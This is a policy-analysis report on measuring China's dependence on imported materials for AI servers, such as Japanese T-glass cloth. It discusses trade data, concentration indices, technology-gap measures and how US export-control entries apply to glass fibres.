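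Separate branches of the supply chain can also lead back to the same company. Nittobo makes both the T-glass under the chip and the low-Dk cloth for the main board, so trouble there could affect two parts of the server that seem unrelated. Some inputs don't appear on a map of traded goods. Grunewald and Phenicie count skilled staff and know-how among the things China's chip industry needs, and Nittobo's decades of practice with difficult glass are an example of such know-how.

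### What different records show

Analysts can find out what a product contains most directly by taking it apart. One teardown featured in TechInsights' *EcoInsights System Carbon Module* examines the Micron memory in Nvidia's HGX B300 system. TechInsights also sells data on more than 70 packaging materials, with quantities based on physical measurements. But a teardown covers only the units examined, and the manufacturer may have other approved suppliers. A laboratory could probably identify the type of glass in a cured substrate, but not which company wove the glass cloth.

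Customs records give the value of a great deal of trade and the countries involved, but they don't distinguish between goods that share a customs code. The international codes for woven glass fabric depend on features such as weave, width and coating, not thermal expansion or dielectric constant, so T-glass can share a code with cloth for ordinary circuit boards. A country that imports $100 million of cloth under one code and exports $300 million looks self-sufficient, even if everything it imports is T-glass that it cannot make. A high price per kilogram may indicate special cloth, but thin ordinary cloth also costs more per kilogram than thick cloth.

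Trade figures between two countries can also miss dependencies that pass through a third. If a Taiwanese company buys Japanese cloth, presses it into laminate and ships the laminate to Shenzhen, Chinese customs officers record an import from Taiwan. China's dependence on the Japanese weaver doesn't appear in the China-Japan trade figures.

Company accounts can help analysts estimate market shares. The Chinese company Anji had revenue of about $31 million in 2017, and the world market for the polishing slurries it sells was about $790 million, so CSET put its share at about 4 percent. This method works when a company sells little else. It would fail badly for Ajinomoto, which gets most of its revenue from food, unless the accounts reported its chip-packaging film separately. Listing prospectuses often include a chapter of market rankings, such as the CIC research on PCB makers. The company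 seeking the listing normally pays for that research and has a reason to prefer market definitions under which it ranks well.

Many other market shares come from research firms and industry bodies, and outsiders can rarely check them. Some figures in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset* come from such sources. The researchers who compiled it considered these sources credible but could not vet their methods in detail. Research firms also decide which categories to count. SEMI, a chip industry association, lists "organic substrates" as a typical packaging material, next to lead frames and moulding compounds. An analyst who treats these substrates as a finished item has no reason to ask about the film and cloth they contain.

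Interviews can fill in what records leave out, such as whether a customer has qualified a new cloth or why a buyer avoids a local supplier. But the people who know most usually have a stake in the answer. An engineer at the leading supplier has reason to say a material is hard to copy, and an engineer at a challenger has reason to say their company's version is nearly ready. Customers who have tested both products are probably more reliable, though they may not be free to talk.

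### Chinese parts in Vietnamese and Indian boards

Analysts use shipment-level databases to try to trace goods back beyond the last border they crossed. These databases link records of individual consignments, so a user can follow a company's sales back to its purchases. *How Electronics Brands and Manufacturers Can Overcome Trade Shocks with AI* (2025), a guide from Altana, which sells such a database, reports that Vietnamese manufacturers sent the United States more than 7,000 shipments of PCBs in 2024, worth about $78 million. Roughly 20 percent of that trade included Chinese components from earlier in the supply chain. Indian manufacturers sent about $23 million worth, and more than 61 percent of it included Chinese parts.

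These percentages are the share of trade that contained any Chinese part, not the value of the Chinese parts themselves. If they are shares of trade value, they cover about $16 million of Vietnamese boards and $14 million of Indian ones, and a board with a single Chinese capacitor would count at its full value.

Altana names integrated circuits, telecommunications equipment, transformers, diodes and capacitors as the most common parts. Factories mount such parts on a board after the board is made. Altana doesn't mention bare-board materials such as copper foil, laminate or glass cloth, so its finding seems to concern assembled boards and doesn't establish where those materials came from.

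The Global Electronics Association reports that Vietnam and India depend heavily on components from China, Taiwan and South Korea. Between 2017 and 2023, imports of electronics inputs rose by 83 percent in Vietnam and 122 percent in India, according to the association. India's electronics exports grew by 380 percent over the same period, so it may have used fewer foreign parts per dollar of exports by 2023. This is uncertain because some of the imported parts go into goods sold in India.

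Even a good shipment database has gaps. Altana advertises that within 90 days a customer can see at least 75 percent of its suppliers' suppliers and at least 60 percent of those further up the chain. For a server maker, the companies that weave cloth or make insulating film are in the second group, where up to 40 percent of suppliers might be missing even if Altana meets its standard. Altana's PCB figures follow goods bound for the United States, so they measure American exposure to China. To find American or allied leverage, an analyst would need equally good records of what Chinese factories buy.

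### Headquarters and factories

Analysts mapping the supply chain also have to assign each supplier a nationality. The Observatory's dataset, like TPCA's figures, goes by where a company is headquartered, not where its factories are.

The results can change with the country an analyst assigns to a company, even if nothing in the industry has changed. CSET's 2021 survey gives China 97.6 percent of the market for integrated assembly tools, a small class of chip-packaging machine, because it counts the Hong Kong-based company ASM Pacific as Chinese. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, uses the Observatory's data and gives 98 percent to Singapore. The two figures almost certainly describe the same company. An analyst would record a serious American exposure to China from the first figure and a dependence on Singapore from the second, without learning from either where the machines come from.

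As production spreads, a company's headquarters is becoming a less reliable guide to where its goods are made. *The Electronics Supply Chain Has Crossed an Inflection Point*, a study of 942 listed manufacturers by Choi, Fitzgerald and colleagues for the consultancy BCG, reports that 56 percent of those headquartered in Greater China also produce abroad, up from 12 percent in 2017. According to the Rhodium Group, Chinese companies are the leading investors in manufacturing in Southeast Asia and still supply many multinationals with parts, which makes it hard to say what counts as a Chinese good.

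China's share of printed circuit boards (PCBs) varies widely with the measure used. It is larger by factory location than by ownership, and larger still by exports, at about 67 percent according to Altana, which uses United Nations trade data.

### The Supply Chain Explorer

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* is a free online map of the production of advanced logic chips, which include AI processors. It divides production into stages, such as fabrication, and each stage into processes, such as photolithography. It lists the materials and tools each process requires. Some of these have variants, which can have variants of their own, as with the many machines that deposit thin films on a wafer.

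The original dataset behind the map has five tables, which list the stages, the inputs, the companies and countries that provide them, who provides what, and the links between inputs. Each link records that one input either goes into another or is a type of another. To add T-glass, a researcher would enter it as a type of glass cloth that goes into a laminate core. A program could then start from any product and follow the links back to everything that goes into it.

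A filter shades each input by how concentrated its market is among countries. An input gets the darkest shade if companies from one country hold more than 75 percent of the market, and a medium shade if three or fewer countries account for 75 percent. Because the filter counts countries, it gives the same shade to one Japanese company with 80 percent of a market and to ten Japanese companies with 8 percent each. The number of companies matters little to a government hoping for a Japanese export rule, but it matters a lot to a buyer worried about a factory fire. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* describes a July 2025 update that added individual companies' market shares where they were available.

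Lin's examples show why the shading is only a start. Production of the furnaces that grow silicon crystals is highly concentrated, but the Explorer describes these machines as fairly simple and low in value, so other countries could probably begin making them. Japan has 88 percent of the market for wafer handlers, but these are also relatively simple, and companies in five other countries, including China, make them.

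The Explorer's original version did not cover glass cloth, copper foil or laminates. Almost all of its data came from CSET's 2021 survey, which has six entries for packaging materials: lead frames, bond wires, ceramic packages, substrates, encapsulation resins and die-attach materials. The entry for substrates lists producers such as Ibiden and China's Shennan Circuits but doesn't cover ABF or the laminate core. It gives no market shares, only a combined market size of $16.8 billion for all six materials.

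The 2025 update revised the list of inputs and replaced most of the 2019 figures with 2024 ones. However, the new data come largely from a database of chipmaking equipment, which is unlikely to have information on glass cloth. The map's end product is a chip, so it excludes the materials in a server's main board anyway. The Observatory describes the Explorer as a high-level guide for non-specialists, and it serves that purpose well. But if an input is missing from the map, that is not evidence that it is easy to replace.

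### China's own lists

Analysts can also look for the imports that people in China consider hardest to replace. Chinese company announcements and brokers' reports contain some of this information, usually about one product at a time. A broader source is a series of 35 articles in *Science and Technology Daily*, a state-run newspaper, each about a technology that China had to import. The Register reports that the series ran from April to July 2018 and drew on Chinese academics and people in industry. It began the same month the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips.

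CSET studied the series because it names key technologies and their foreign suppliers, and discusses what would happen if those suppliers stopped selling. Chinese policy documents often include complaints that others control key technologies, but they rarely identify the technologies or the suppliers.

All 35 technologies appear in CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints*. Defense One (2024) counts eight that concern the design and manufacture of advanced chips. The summary includes lithography machines, chip design software and photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing circuits, but not package substrates, glass cloth, copper foil or laminates. The closest entry is epoxy for carbon fibre.

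The evidence for the entries varies widely, judging by CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021), a translation of the Chinese education ministry's summary of the series. The entry on indium tin oxide, a coating material for screens, reports that Chinese companies could only make pieces less than 800 millimetres wide, compared with 1,200 abroad, and that China imported about half of the more than 1,000 tonnes it used each year. The entry on ultra-precision polishing offers little beyond the claim that foreign materials and processes are a mystery. The headline on photoresists refers to the semiconductor industry, but the supporting facts are about LCD screens. The entry on electron microscopes wrongly places FEI, an American company, in Japan. An analyst can take leads from such a list but should check each one.

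At best, the list is evidence that well-informed people in China thought an import hard to replace in 2018. It doesn't prove that Chinese companies couldn't make the product. CSET found that many of them bought important components abroad because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and that inventions from Chinese universities often failed to reach the market. A newspaper under the science ministry may also have had reasons to stress some dependencies and leave out others. The absence of T-glass doesn't mean much either, since the list predates the demand for very large AI packages.

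A government can correctly identify a dependence and still misjudge how to end it. China imported the tiny steel balls in ballpoint pen tips, and in 2011 its science ministry started a project to replace them. After five years and 60 million yuan of state funding, a state-owned steelmaker produced a substitute. But The Asymmetric, a newsletter on Chinese industry, reports that China still imports some 80 percent of the balls. The Chinese ones didn't work well with the pen makers' Swiss machines or their Japanese and German ink, and steel mills had little to gain from setting up a production line for so small an output. A supply-chain map should therefore record which inputs have to work together. For example, a Chinese insulating film has to work with the substrate maker's existing lasers and plating baths, as well as match ABF in the laboratory.

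Lists like this also go out of date. Zhang (2025), in *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies*, introduces a translated Chinese article by claiming that China has broken foreign monopolies in 60 to 70 percent of the areas. The article itself concludes only that this share has seen "meaningful breakthroughs or partial progress". Partial progress can leave a country almost as dependent as before. The article puts lithography machines in this category, even though China still cannot make the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips.

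## How foreign dependence and the technology gap are measured

Customs figures look the same whether a country imports a material because it cannot make it or because the foreign version is slightly cheaper. Analysts therefore need to measure both how much of an input a country gets from abroad and how far its own producers are from making it. They can calculate dependence mostly from production and trade statistics. They need evidence about factories and customers to measure the technology gap, and there is no standard method for doing so.

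### Import share and self-sufficiency

The usual measures of dependence start from a country's consumption of a good, which is production plus imports minus exports if stocks don't change:

import share = imports / consumption

self-sufficiency rate = production / consumption

Suppose a country produces 60 units of glass cloth, imports 80 and exports 40. It consumes 100 units, so its import share is 80 percent and its self-sufficiency rate is 60 percent. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent because the country exports some of the cloth it produces. A writer can therefore make the country look dependent or secure by choosing which figure to quote.

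The figures rest on different assumptions about a cut-off. With the import share, the analyst treats every imported unit as lost. With the self-sufficiency rate, the analyst assumes that producers would redirect their exports to customers at home, which would leave a shortage of 40 units. If they could also raise output by 25 units within a year, the shortage would fall to 15. A measure for use in export controls should therefore include a time limit:

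dependence after time t = 1 − (usable domestic output at time t / need)

In the example, dependence is 40 percent at first and 15 percent after a year. But domestic output counts only if it can replace the imports. If the 80 imported units are T-glass and the domestic factories weave only ordinary cloth, the country imports 100 percent of its T-glass, however much ordinary cloth it exports.

A single year's figure also leaves out the trend. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* estimates that foreign companies still have roughly three quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment. But since mid-2024, sales there by the five largest foreign suppliers have fallen by about 3 percent a year, while sales by the five largest Chinese suppliers have grown by 36 percent a year. If the whole market followed these rates, the Chinese share would rise from 25 to 48 percent in three years.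 The actual rise will probably be slower, because growth from a small base tends to slow and Chinese suppliers are likely to master the most difficult machines last.

Rhodium also converts market shares into scores from 0 to 4 and averages them across products to score each part of the AI industry. Averages are useful for comparing whole industries but can hide a chokepoint. A country that makes all it needs of nine essential inputs and none of a tenth has an average self-sufficiency of 90 percent but can't make the product on its own. Rhodium describes such a case in Chinese AI chips, where a lack of high-bandwidth memory limits the number of finished accelerators however many processor dies China produces.

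### Concentration by company and by country

Dependence is more dangerous when there are few sellers. The standard measure of this is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of all sellers' market shares. Squaring gives large sellers more weight. With shares in percent, the index runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny sellers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. If four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score, here about 3.3.

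If the two largest companies are in one country and each of the other two is in a country of its own, the countries' shares are 70, 20 and 10 percent. The index is then 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400, which is equivalent to fewer than two equal sellers. It has risen by 2,400, twice the product of the two combined shares (2 × 40 × 30), although no company has grown. Grouping companies by country can only raise the index or leave it unchanged.

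The concentration index for high-bandwidth memory depends on whether producers are counted by company, by country or as a group of countries acting together. *Artificial Intelligence* gives an index of 4,174 for the three producers. Rhodium estimates that South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung together hold roughly 85 percent of the market and the American company Micron holds 15 percent, which implies a country-level index of about 7,450. If South Korea and the United States acted together, they would control the whole market and the index would be 10,000. Grouping also matters for tools that bond and align silicon wafers. Lin puts an Austrian company's share of that market at 83 percent and a German company's at 13 percent. The index is about 7,060 if the two countries act separately and about 9,220 if they act together.

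An analyst should therefore decide who would impose a control before calculating the index. The choice makes little difference for ABF, where Ajinomoto's 97.1 percent share alone contributes about 9,430 points to the index. It matters more for copper-clad laminate, because companies in several countries sell it.

When US competition authorities judge company mergers, they consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Country-level scores are higher for the reason just given, so a great many ordinary goods would exceed that threshold. *Artificial Intelligence* gives chip design tools an index of 2,030 and advanced packaging 8,100. Both count as highly concentrated, but a buyer of packaging has far less choice. The index also doesn't measure spare capacity. A seller with 10 percent of a market might be able to double its output in a year or unable to expand at all.

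### The European Commission's screen

The European Union has tried to apply such measures to everything it imports. The European Commission's *Strategic dependencies and capacities* (2021) covers more than 5,000 products, each defined by a six-digit customs code. It classifies a product as dependent if it passes three thresholds:

| Indicator | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | HHI of imports from outside the EU, with shares as fractions | Above 0.4 |
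| Importance of outside supply | Imports from outside the EU / all imports, including trade between members | Above 0.5 |
| Difficulty of substitution | Imports from outside the EU / all exports, including trade between members | Above 1 |

An index of 0.4 is the same as 4,000 on the 10,000-point scale, and is equivalent to 2.5 suppliers of equal size. The Commission chose 0.4 as a stricter test than the 0.25 that economists often use.

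Suppose EU countries import €90 million of a product from outside the bloc, with 60 percent from one country and 20 percent from each of two others. The concentration, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. If members also buy €60 million from each other, outside supply accounts for 0.6 of all imports. If their total exports are €80 million, the ratio of outside imports to exports is 1.1. The product passes all three thresholds and goes on the list. With exports of €100 million, that ratio would be 0.9 and the product would not be listed, even though its foreign suppliers were the same.

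The Commission found about 390 products for which the EU depended on foreign suppliers, of which 137 belonged to sensitive industries such as health and electronics. Those 137 made up about 6 percent of the value of imports from outside the EU, and China supplied about half of that. The Commission judged 34 of them more vulnerable because the EU had little scope to buy them elsewhere or produce more of them in Europe.

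Commission economists later revised the method. Arjona, Connell García and Herghelegiu (2023), in *An enhanced methodology to monitor the EU's strategic dependencies and vulnerabilities*, identified 204 products. They kept the three criteria but also ranked products on all three combined and selected the top tenth, as they explain in World Commerce Review. Arjona, Connell and colleagues (2025), in *DG GROW's Supply Chain Analytics Hub*, put these products at 9.2 percent of import value. They also describe a test for "single points of failure", where a few countries account for most of the world's production of a product and many other countries' trade depends on them. Nearly 20 percent of the 204 products fall into the highest risk category. This test corrects a weakness of the original screen, which covered the EU's current suppliers but not whether alternatives existed.

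The high-risk group includes laptops, mobile phones and LED lights, and the wider list includes surgical gloves, which European companies know how to make. The screen finds heavy dependence, as the Commission intended, but an analyst who used it to choose export controls would select many goods that a determined importer could learn to make fairly quickly.

The Commission would have preferred production data to exports in its third indicator, but the figures had too many gaps at this level of detail. Exports understate domestic capacity when factories sell mostly at home. They can also hide dependence on goods that are much harder to make than others under the same customs code. If a country imports T-glass but exports large amounts of ordinary glass cloth under the same code, its ratio of imports to exports can stay far below the threshold.

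An analyst studying China would need to adapt the screen. The second indicator is meaningless for a single country because all its imports come from abroad, so only concentration and the ratio of imports to exports remain. Both can misrepresent China's chip industry. Arjona and colleagues report another Commission measure, the External Vulnerability Index, which runs from 0 (low) to 1 (high) and is based on trade dependence, prices and comparative advantage. In semiconductors, China scores 0.18, the United States 0.20 and the EU 0.22. On this measure China is the least vulnerable of the three, even though US rules bar it from buying high-bandwidth memory. China's large trade in ordinary chips probably improves its score, but those chips can't replace the advanced ones it cannot buy.

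### Five measures of the technology gap

The most common measure of a technology gap is the number of years between the leader's first sale of a product and the follower's first sale of an equivalent one. About two years after the US controls of October 2022, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put China's lag in advanced processor chips at about five years. It compared a process that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC shipped in 2023 with two from its Taiwanese rival TSMC, one from 2018 and one from 2020. The lag is five years if SMIC's process is equivalent to the older TSMC process, and three if it is equivalent to the newer one.

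Even a correct estimate of the lag doesn't show how long catching up will take. A Chinese company that now sells what the leader sold five years ago may need more than five years to match today's best product if it can't get the machines the leader used, or less if it is improving faster than the leader did. The lag can also differ between related products. Rhodium puts the Chinese memory maker CXMT two to three years behind in conventional memory chips, but says CXMT's plan to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory is still unproven.

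The best grade in volume production is a better guide to present capability. For a glass maker, this means the lowest thermal expansion or dielectric constant of any cloth it regularly ships, not counting samples or announced products. This measure is harder to exaggerate, though an analyst still has to decide how much output counts as volume.

Yield determines both quantity and cost:

good output = units started × yield

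cost per good unit = cost per unit started / yield

Each good unit has to cover the cost of 1.25 attempts at a yield of 80 percent, and of five attempts at 20 percent. Yield strongly affects Rhodium's forecasts for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. With Rhodium's most pessimistic yield and a quarter of China's "7 nm" capacity, China could make processor dies for about 1.2 million chips in 2027. With a 50 percent yield and half the capacity, it could make enough for more than 6 million. Doubling the capacity doubles output, so yield must account for the remaining factor of about 2.5, which suggests that the pessimistic scenario assumes a yield of roughly 20 percent.

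A government can subsidise poor yields if it wants the chips badly enough. Subsidising them would be easier for a cheap material than for a processor, provided the factory can find the defective pieces before shipping them. A flaw in a substrate's glass cloth that appears only after the chip is mounted could waste an accelerator worth thousands of times as much as the cloth.

Qualification shows whether customers trust the product. Glass cloth may need approval from the laminate maker, the substrate maker and the chip company. Testing also improves the product. An older CSET analysis of chipmaking equipment found that toolmakers need years of trials and feedback from buyers to reach the yield and speed that chip factories demand. Chinese toolmakers had trouble finding buyers willing to take part, so they couldn't improve their machines enough to attract customers.

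The remaining measure, time to replace, is closest to what a policymaker wants to know, but analysts can only estimate it. A new supplier has to develop the product, build a plant, raise the yield and pass qualification. Analysts who agree on how long each step takes can still reach very different totals if they disagree on how much the steps overlap. For example, if a plant takes 18 months to build, yields take another year to reach a good level and qualification takes two years, these three steps take four and a half years in sequence. They take only two and a half if customers start testing samples from a pilot line on the day construction begins.

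Existing suppliers' plans offer a rough check. Li reports that Nittobo is spending an additional ¥20 billion (about $127 million) on its T-glass expansion and won't reach its capacity target until fiscal 2029. Nittobo already has the recipe and the customers, so a newcomer would probably need longer to add as much capacity. Delays are even longer in mining, where rare earth projects outside China take about eight years on average, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited by Rhodium.

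Copying the original isn't the only way to replace it. The country might find another seller or redesign the product to do without the material, so the relevant figure is the shortest of the three:

time to replace = minimum (time to copy, time to find another seller, time to redesign)

The American company Advanced Chip and Circuit Materials is expanding a Wisconsin factory that makes insulating materials for AI hardware without T-glass or quartz cloth, according to Evertiq's *ACCM expands US capacity for AI substrate materials that don’t rely* (2026). If these materials suit large packages, American buyers could replace T-glass sooner than they could copy it. Chinese buyers would gain less because the US government could restrict their export, though Chinese engineers might learn from the product that such a design is possible.

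### Making glass cloth and being qualified to supply it

The five measures give different impressions of China's position in low-expansion glass cloth:

| Measure | Chinese producers' position |
|---|---|
| Years behind | Hard to date, because no Chinese equivalent of T-glass has entered the market in earnest |
| Best grade in volume production | Below T-glass |
| Yield | Too low to compete |
| Qualification | Nvidia has certified a Chinese quartz cloth, which could be a substitute |
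| Time to replace | Probably several years by copying, perhaps less by redesign |

Someone in China can probably make such cloth in small amounts and with a lot of waste, but Chinese companies do not appear to be qualified to supply it for large AI processors, apart from the possible substitute.

The same distinction applies to new suppliers elsewhere. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) lists four barriers to entry: the glass recipe, melting the glass and drawing it into fibre, weaving very thin cloth, and customer certification. The Taiwanese companies Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech are moving into high-end cloth, but DIGITIMES counts new capacity as effective only once yields have risen and customers have approved the product. Wang's *Fulltech sees low DK2 shipments rising, starts M9 quartz cloth certification* (2026) reports that Fulltech already ships low-Dk2 cloth,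 the second generation of low-Dk glass, but was only beginning certification of its quartz cloth in June. An analyst counting companies able to make quartz cloth that month would have included Fulltech, even though it could not yet supply customers who needed approved cloth.

Three accurate figures for the same factory's capacity can differ widely. A factory might have enough looms to weave a million square metres of cloth a year. At a yield of 40 percent, it would produce 400,000 square metres of good cloth. If the customers who had approved the cloth needed only 100,000, the factory could replace only that much of the market leader's supply.

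Even the smallest figure can be misleading for a proposed export control, because customers set their standards while they can still buy from Nittobo. A Chinese chip company that lost access to T-glass might approve worse cloth and accept more package failures. It would also have a strong reason to work with local weavers, the kind of customer collaboration that CSET found Chinese toolmakers lacked. Qualified supply is therefore a low estimate of what China would have after a cut-off, and installed capacity is a high one. The true figure probably lies between them and would move towards the higher one over time.

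### The University of Virginia study

*Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025), from the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute (NSDPI), uses trade data to look for countries that would be hard to replace. It appeared in four parts between April and July, and the July part covers lock-in and substitutability.

The April part describes the basic data. NSDPI matched 18 materials used in electronics, including gallium, cobalt and photoresist, to six-digit customs codes in Comtrade, the United Nations trade database. This produced 79,780 records of countries' annual exports between 1988 and 2024. NSDPI then calculated each country's share of exports and an HHI for each product. For 13 products, a single country accounted for more than half of world exports by value in at least one year of the past decade.

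They also modelled the trade as a network, with countries as points and arrows from exporters to importers. This lets an analyst take indirect connections into account. One of the measures they used is PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. In its standard form, adapted to trade, it is

country's score = (1 − d)/N + d × sum of (each partner's score × share of that partner's exports going to the country)

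N is the number of countries and d is usually 0.85. A country scores highly if it trades with others that score highly. If the arrows run from exporter to importer, countries that import a lot get higher scores, so an analyst looking for indispensable suppliers has to reverse the arrows.

In May, NSDPI tested the networks by removing countries. For many materials, removing the best-connected 10 percent broke the network into pieces. In June, it used data from 2017 to 2024 to rank countries by the shock their removal would cause. The United States was especially exposed to exporters of processed inputs, above all China, the United Kingdom, Germany and the rest of the EU. China generally depended less on its suppliers but relied heavily on Brazil, Myanmar and Thailand.

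These simulations show what happens if a country disappears and nobody adjusts. In July the researchers examined whether other countries could replace it. They combined network analysis with machine learning to find countries that both strongly affect the flow of a material and export in an unusual pattern, a combination that may make them hard to replace. They then studied the top-ranked countries individually and looked for possible substitutes. The method identified the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan.

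Some of these results make sense. Congo is the leading source of mined cobalt, and Turkey has the largest known deposits of boron. But NSDPI acknowledges that its first results underweight China's structural importance and that the method needs more validation. Underweighting China is a serious failing in a study of electronics materials, because China produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium and in most years has accounted for about three quarters of the value of world rare earth exports.

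The summary of the July part doesn't explain the error, but the method could have caused it in two ways. An algorithm that looks for unusual export patterns may favour countries that specialise in one or two materials over China, which exports almost everything. Export data also leave out domestic use, and Chinese factories consume much of the material China produces. A country that turns its rare earths into magnets at home has at least as much leverage as one that exports the raw metal, but it would look smaller in data on raw-material exports.

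The study is also a better guide to geography than to the technology gap. Turkey is hard to replace as a supplier because it has boron deposits, and Japan because its companies have expertise in photoresist. Other countries can slowly acquire expertise, but they can't create a boron deposit. The study's 18 materials don't include glass cloth, copper foil or insulating film, and six-digit codes are too broad to separate the best grades from the rest.

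### Preference and necessity

NSDPI warns that measures based on current trade may fail to distinguish habit and preference from real constraints. A buyer may stay with a supplier because its product is the only one that works, because switching would take a year of testing, or because it is 3 percent cheaper. All three buyers add equally to the supplier's market share, but a cut-off would stop the first's production, delay the second by a year and barely affect the third.

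Dependence on a supplier is easier to distinguish from mere preference during a shortage than during normal trading. *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reports that orders from laminate makers have left both Nittobo and Taiwan Glass short of capacity, and that low-expansion and low-Dk2 cloth are the scarcest kinds. If buyers merely preferred these suppliers, many would have switched by now. Their willingness to wait suggests that they have no approved alternative. It doesn't prove that nobody else could make the cloth, because buyers might also wait if testing a new supplier would take longer than the shortage.

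The Commission's Supply Chain Alert Notification system, which Arjona and colleagues describe, flags a product when its import price rises and the quantity falls, which suggests a supply problem. A fall in both usually means weaker demand. The system also flags products whose prices rise faster than their quantities, because buyers who keep paying much higher prices probably need the product. The test works less well for T-glass because Nittobo has deliberately limited its price increases, so even a severe shortage could produce only a modest price rise.

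Over longer periods, analysts can study how easily buyers switch to other products. *Quantifying strategic dependance* (2026) builds an index from substitutability and the welfare a country would lose without a good. Basic metals rank high on the index although their imports are only moderately concentrated. Many textiles and foods have highly concentrated imports but matter less because buyers can easily replace them. Only four of the index's top 30 products are on the Commission's list. The ranking is fairly stable, since 22 of the top 30 products in 2019 were also in the top 30 in 2002, whereas only 23 percent of products kept their strategic classification under threshold-based measures. The index suits a government worried about its whole economy, but it could miss a material that an AI chip program depends on if losing that material would hardly affect national welfare.

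The most direct evidence comes from trials. If a Chinese substrate maker has tested local film on its own production line and rejected it, it probably needs the imported film, at least for that product. If it has never tested the local film, its imports are weak evidence of what the local producer can do. The reason for a rejection also matters. A film that cracks has a technical problem, but one rejected only for costing 10 percent more would become attractive as soon as the imported film was unavailable. Companies rarely publish trial results, so analysts often have to infer them from repeat orders. A first order may only be for testing, but a customer that comes back for production quantities has probably approved the material.

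## How gaps in the export rules are found

Once an analyst knows that Chinese substrate makers need Japanese glass cloth, they still have to find out whether any government restricts its sale. Searching a control list for "T-glass" won't answer this, because control lists rarely use trade names. Their entries describe goods by composition and performance. Officials wrote many of these entries for other industries, so a material for circuit boards can fall under an entry meant for missiles or uranium centrifuges.

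### Six questions about coverage

It helps to check coverage in a fixed order:

1. Does an entry on the control list describe the item?
2. If the entry has a technical threshold, does the item meet it?
3. For which destinations, customers and uses does the entry require a licence?
4. When companies apply for a licence, does the government usually grant it?
5. Does the government have jurisdiction over the goods where they are actually made?
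6. Do the other countries that supply the item restrict it too?

An item can be on the list and still go to China without a licence. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, code 1C998 covers several heat-resistant plastics, including PEEK. They are controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, which mainly affects trade with countries such as Iran, North Korea and Syria. An analyst who checked only whether PEEK was listed would record it as restricted, although most Chinese customers can buy it without a licence.

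Licensing policy can also change while the list stays the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence, but their chances of getting one improved. One of the conditions in the Federal Register caps shipments to China and Macau at 50 percent of the quantity of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States.

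Companies can still export to firms on the Entity List if BIS grants them a license. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Huawei was on the list throughout, and BIS added SMIC in December 2020. Actual shipments may have been smaller than the approved amount.

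With answers to all six questions, an analyst can estimate the size of the regulatory gap:

regulatory gap = 1 − sum of (each country's share of supply × fraction of that supply it restricts)

Suppose three countries supply 70, 20 and 10 percent of a material. If only the largest supplier restricts exports and it refuses every licence, the gap is the remaining 30 percent. If it approves licences for half of its trade, it restricts only 35 percent of supply and the gap is 65 percent. This estimate describes current trade and doesn't account for the two smaller suppliers' spare capacity, which might be zero or enough to replace everything the largest one withholds.

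### The fibre entries and T-glass

Three entries on the US list could apply to glass cloth. All three use specific modulus, which measures how stiff a fibre is for its weight:

specific modulus = Young's modulus / (density × gravitational acceleration)

*Fibre-reinforced Polymer Composites*, a table of material properties, gives ordinary E-glass a Young's modulus of 72.5 gigapascals and a density of 2,630 kilograms per cubic metre, so its specific modulus is about 2.8 million metres. S-glass, a stronger type with more silica and alumina, has a Young's modulus of 88 gigapascals and a density of 2,490 kilograms per cubic metre, so its specific modulus is 3.6 million metres.

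Entry 1C210 covers glass fibres with a specific modulus of at least 3.18 million metres and a specific tensile strength of at least 76,200 metres. It is meant to keep strong fibres out of nuclear programmes, and exports of these fibres to China generally require a licence. S-glass and E-glass both easily meet the strength threshold, but only S-glass is stiff enough to meet the modulus threshold.

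T-glass also has more silica and alumina than E-glass. If it has the same density as S-glass, it needs a Young's modulus of about 78 gigapascals to meet the stiffness threshold. Nitto Boseki (Nittobo)'s product page *High-strength thin-walled GFRP (Prototype)* describes a high-strength glass fibre that expands little when heated. Nittobo doesn't identify that fibre as T-glass, but the combination of properties makes it plausible that T-glass is stiff enough to meet the threshold in 1C210.

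Entry 1C210 is also limited by product form, and applies only to continuous single filaments, yarns, rovings, tows and tapes. It doesn't mention cloth, although the definition of "tape" includes interlaced yarns, which could describe a woven fabric. Few people in the industry would call a wide roll of cloth a tape, but an exporter would need a classification from BIS to be sure.

If the cloth falls outside 1C210, it may still come under 1C990. This entry has the same thresholds and covers fibres for composite structures, but it controls them only for anti-terrorism reasons. An American company might therefore need a licence to send T-glass yarn to a Chinese weaver but not to send the finished cloth to a Chinese laminate maker.

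The remaining entry, 1C010, does include fabrics, based on the properties of their fibres. A material that is at least half silica is controlled only if it has a specific modulus above 2.54 million metres, which even E-glass reaches, and a melting, softening or decomposition point above 1,649 °C. E-glass and S-glass soften hundreds of degrees below that, and T-glass almost certainly does too.

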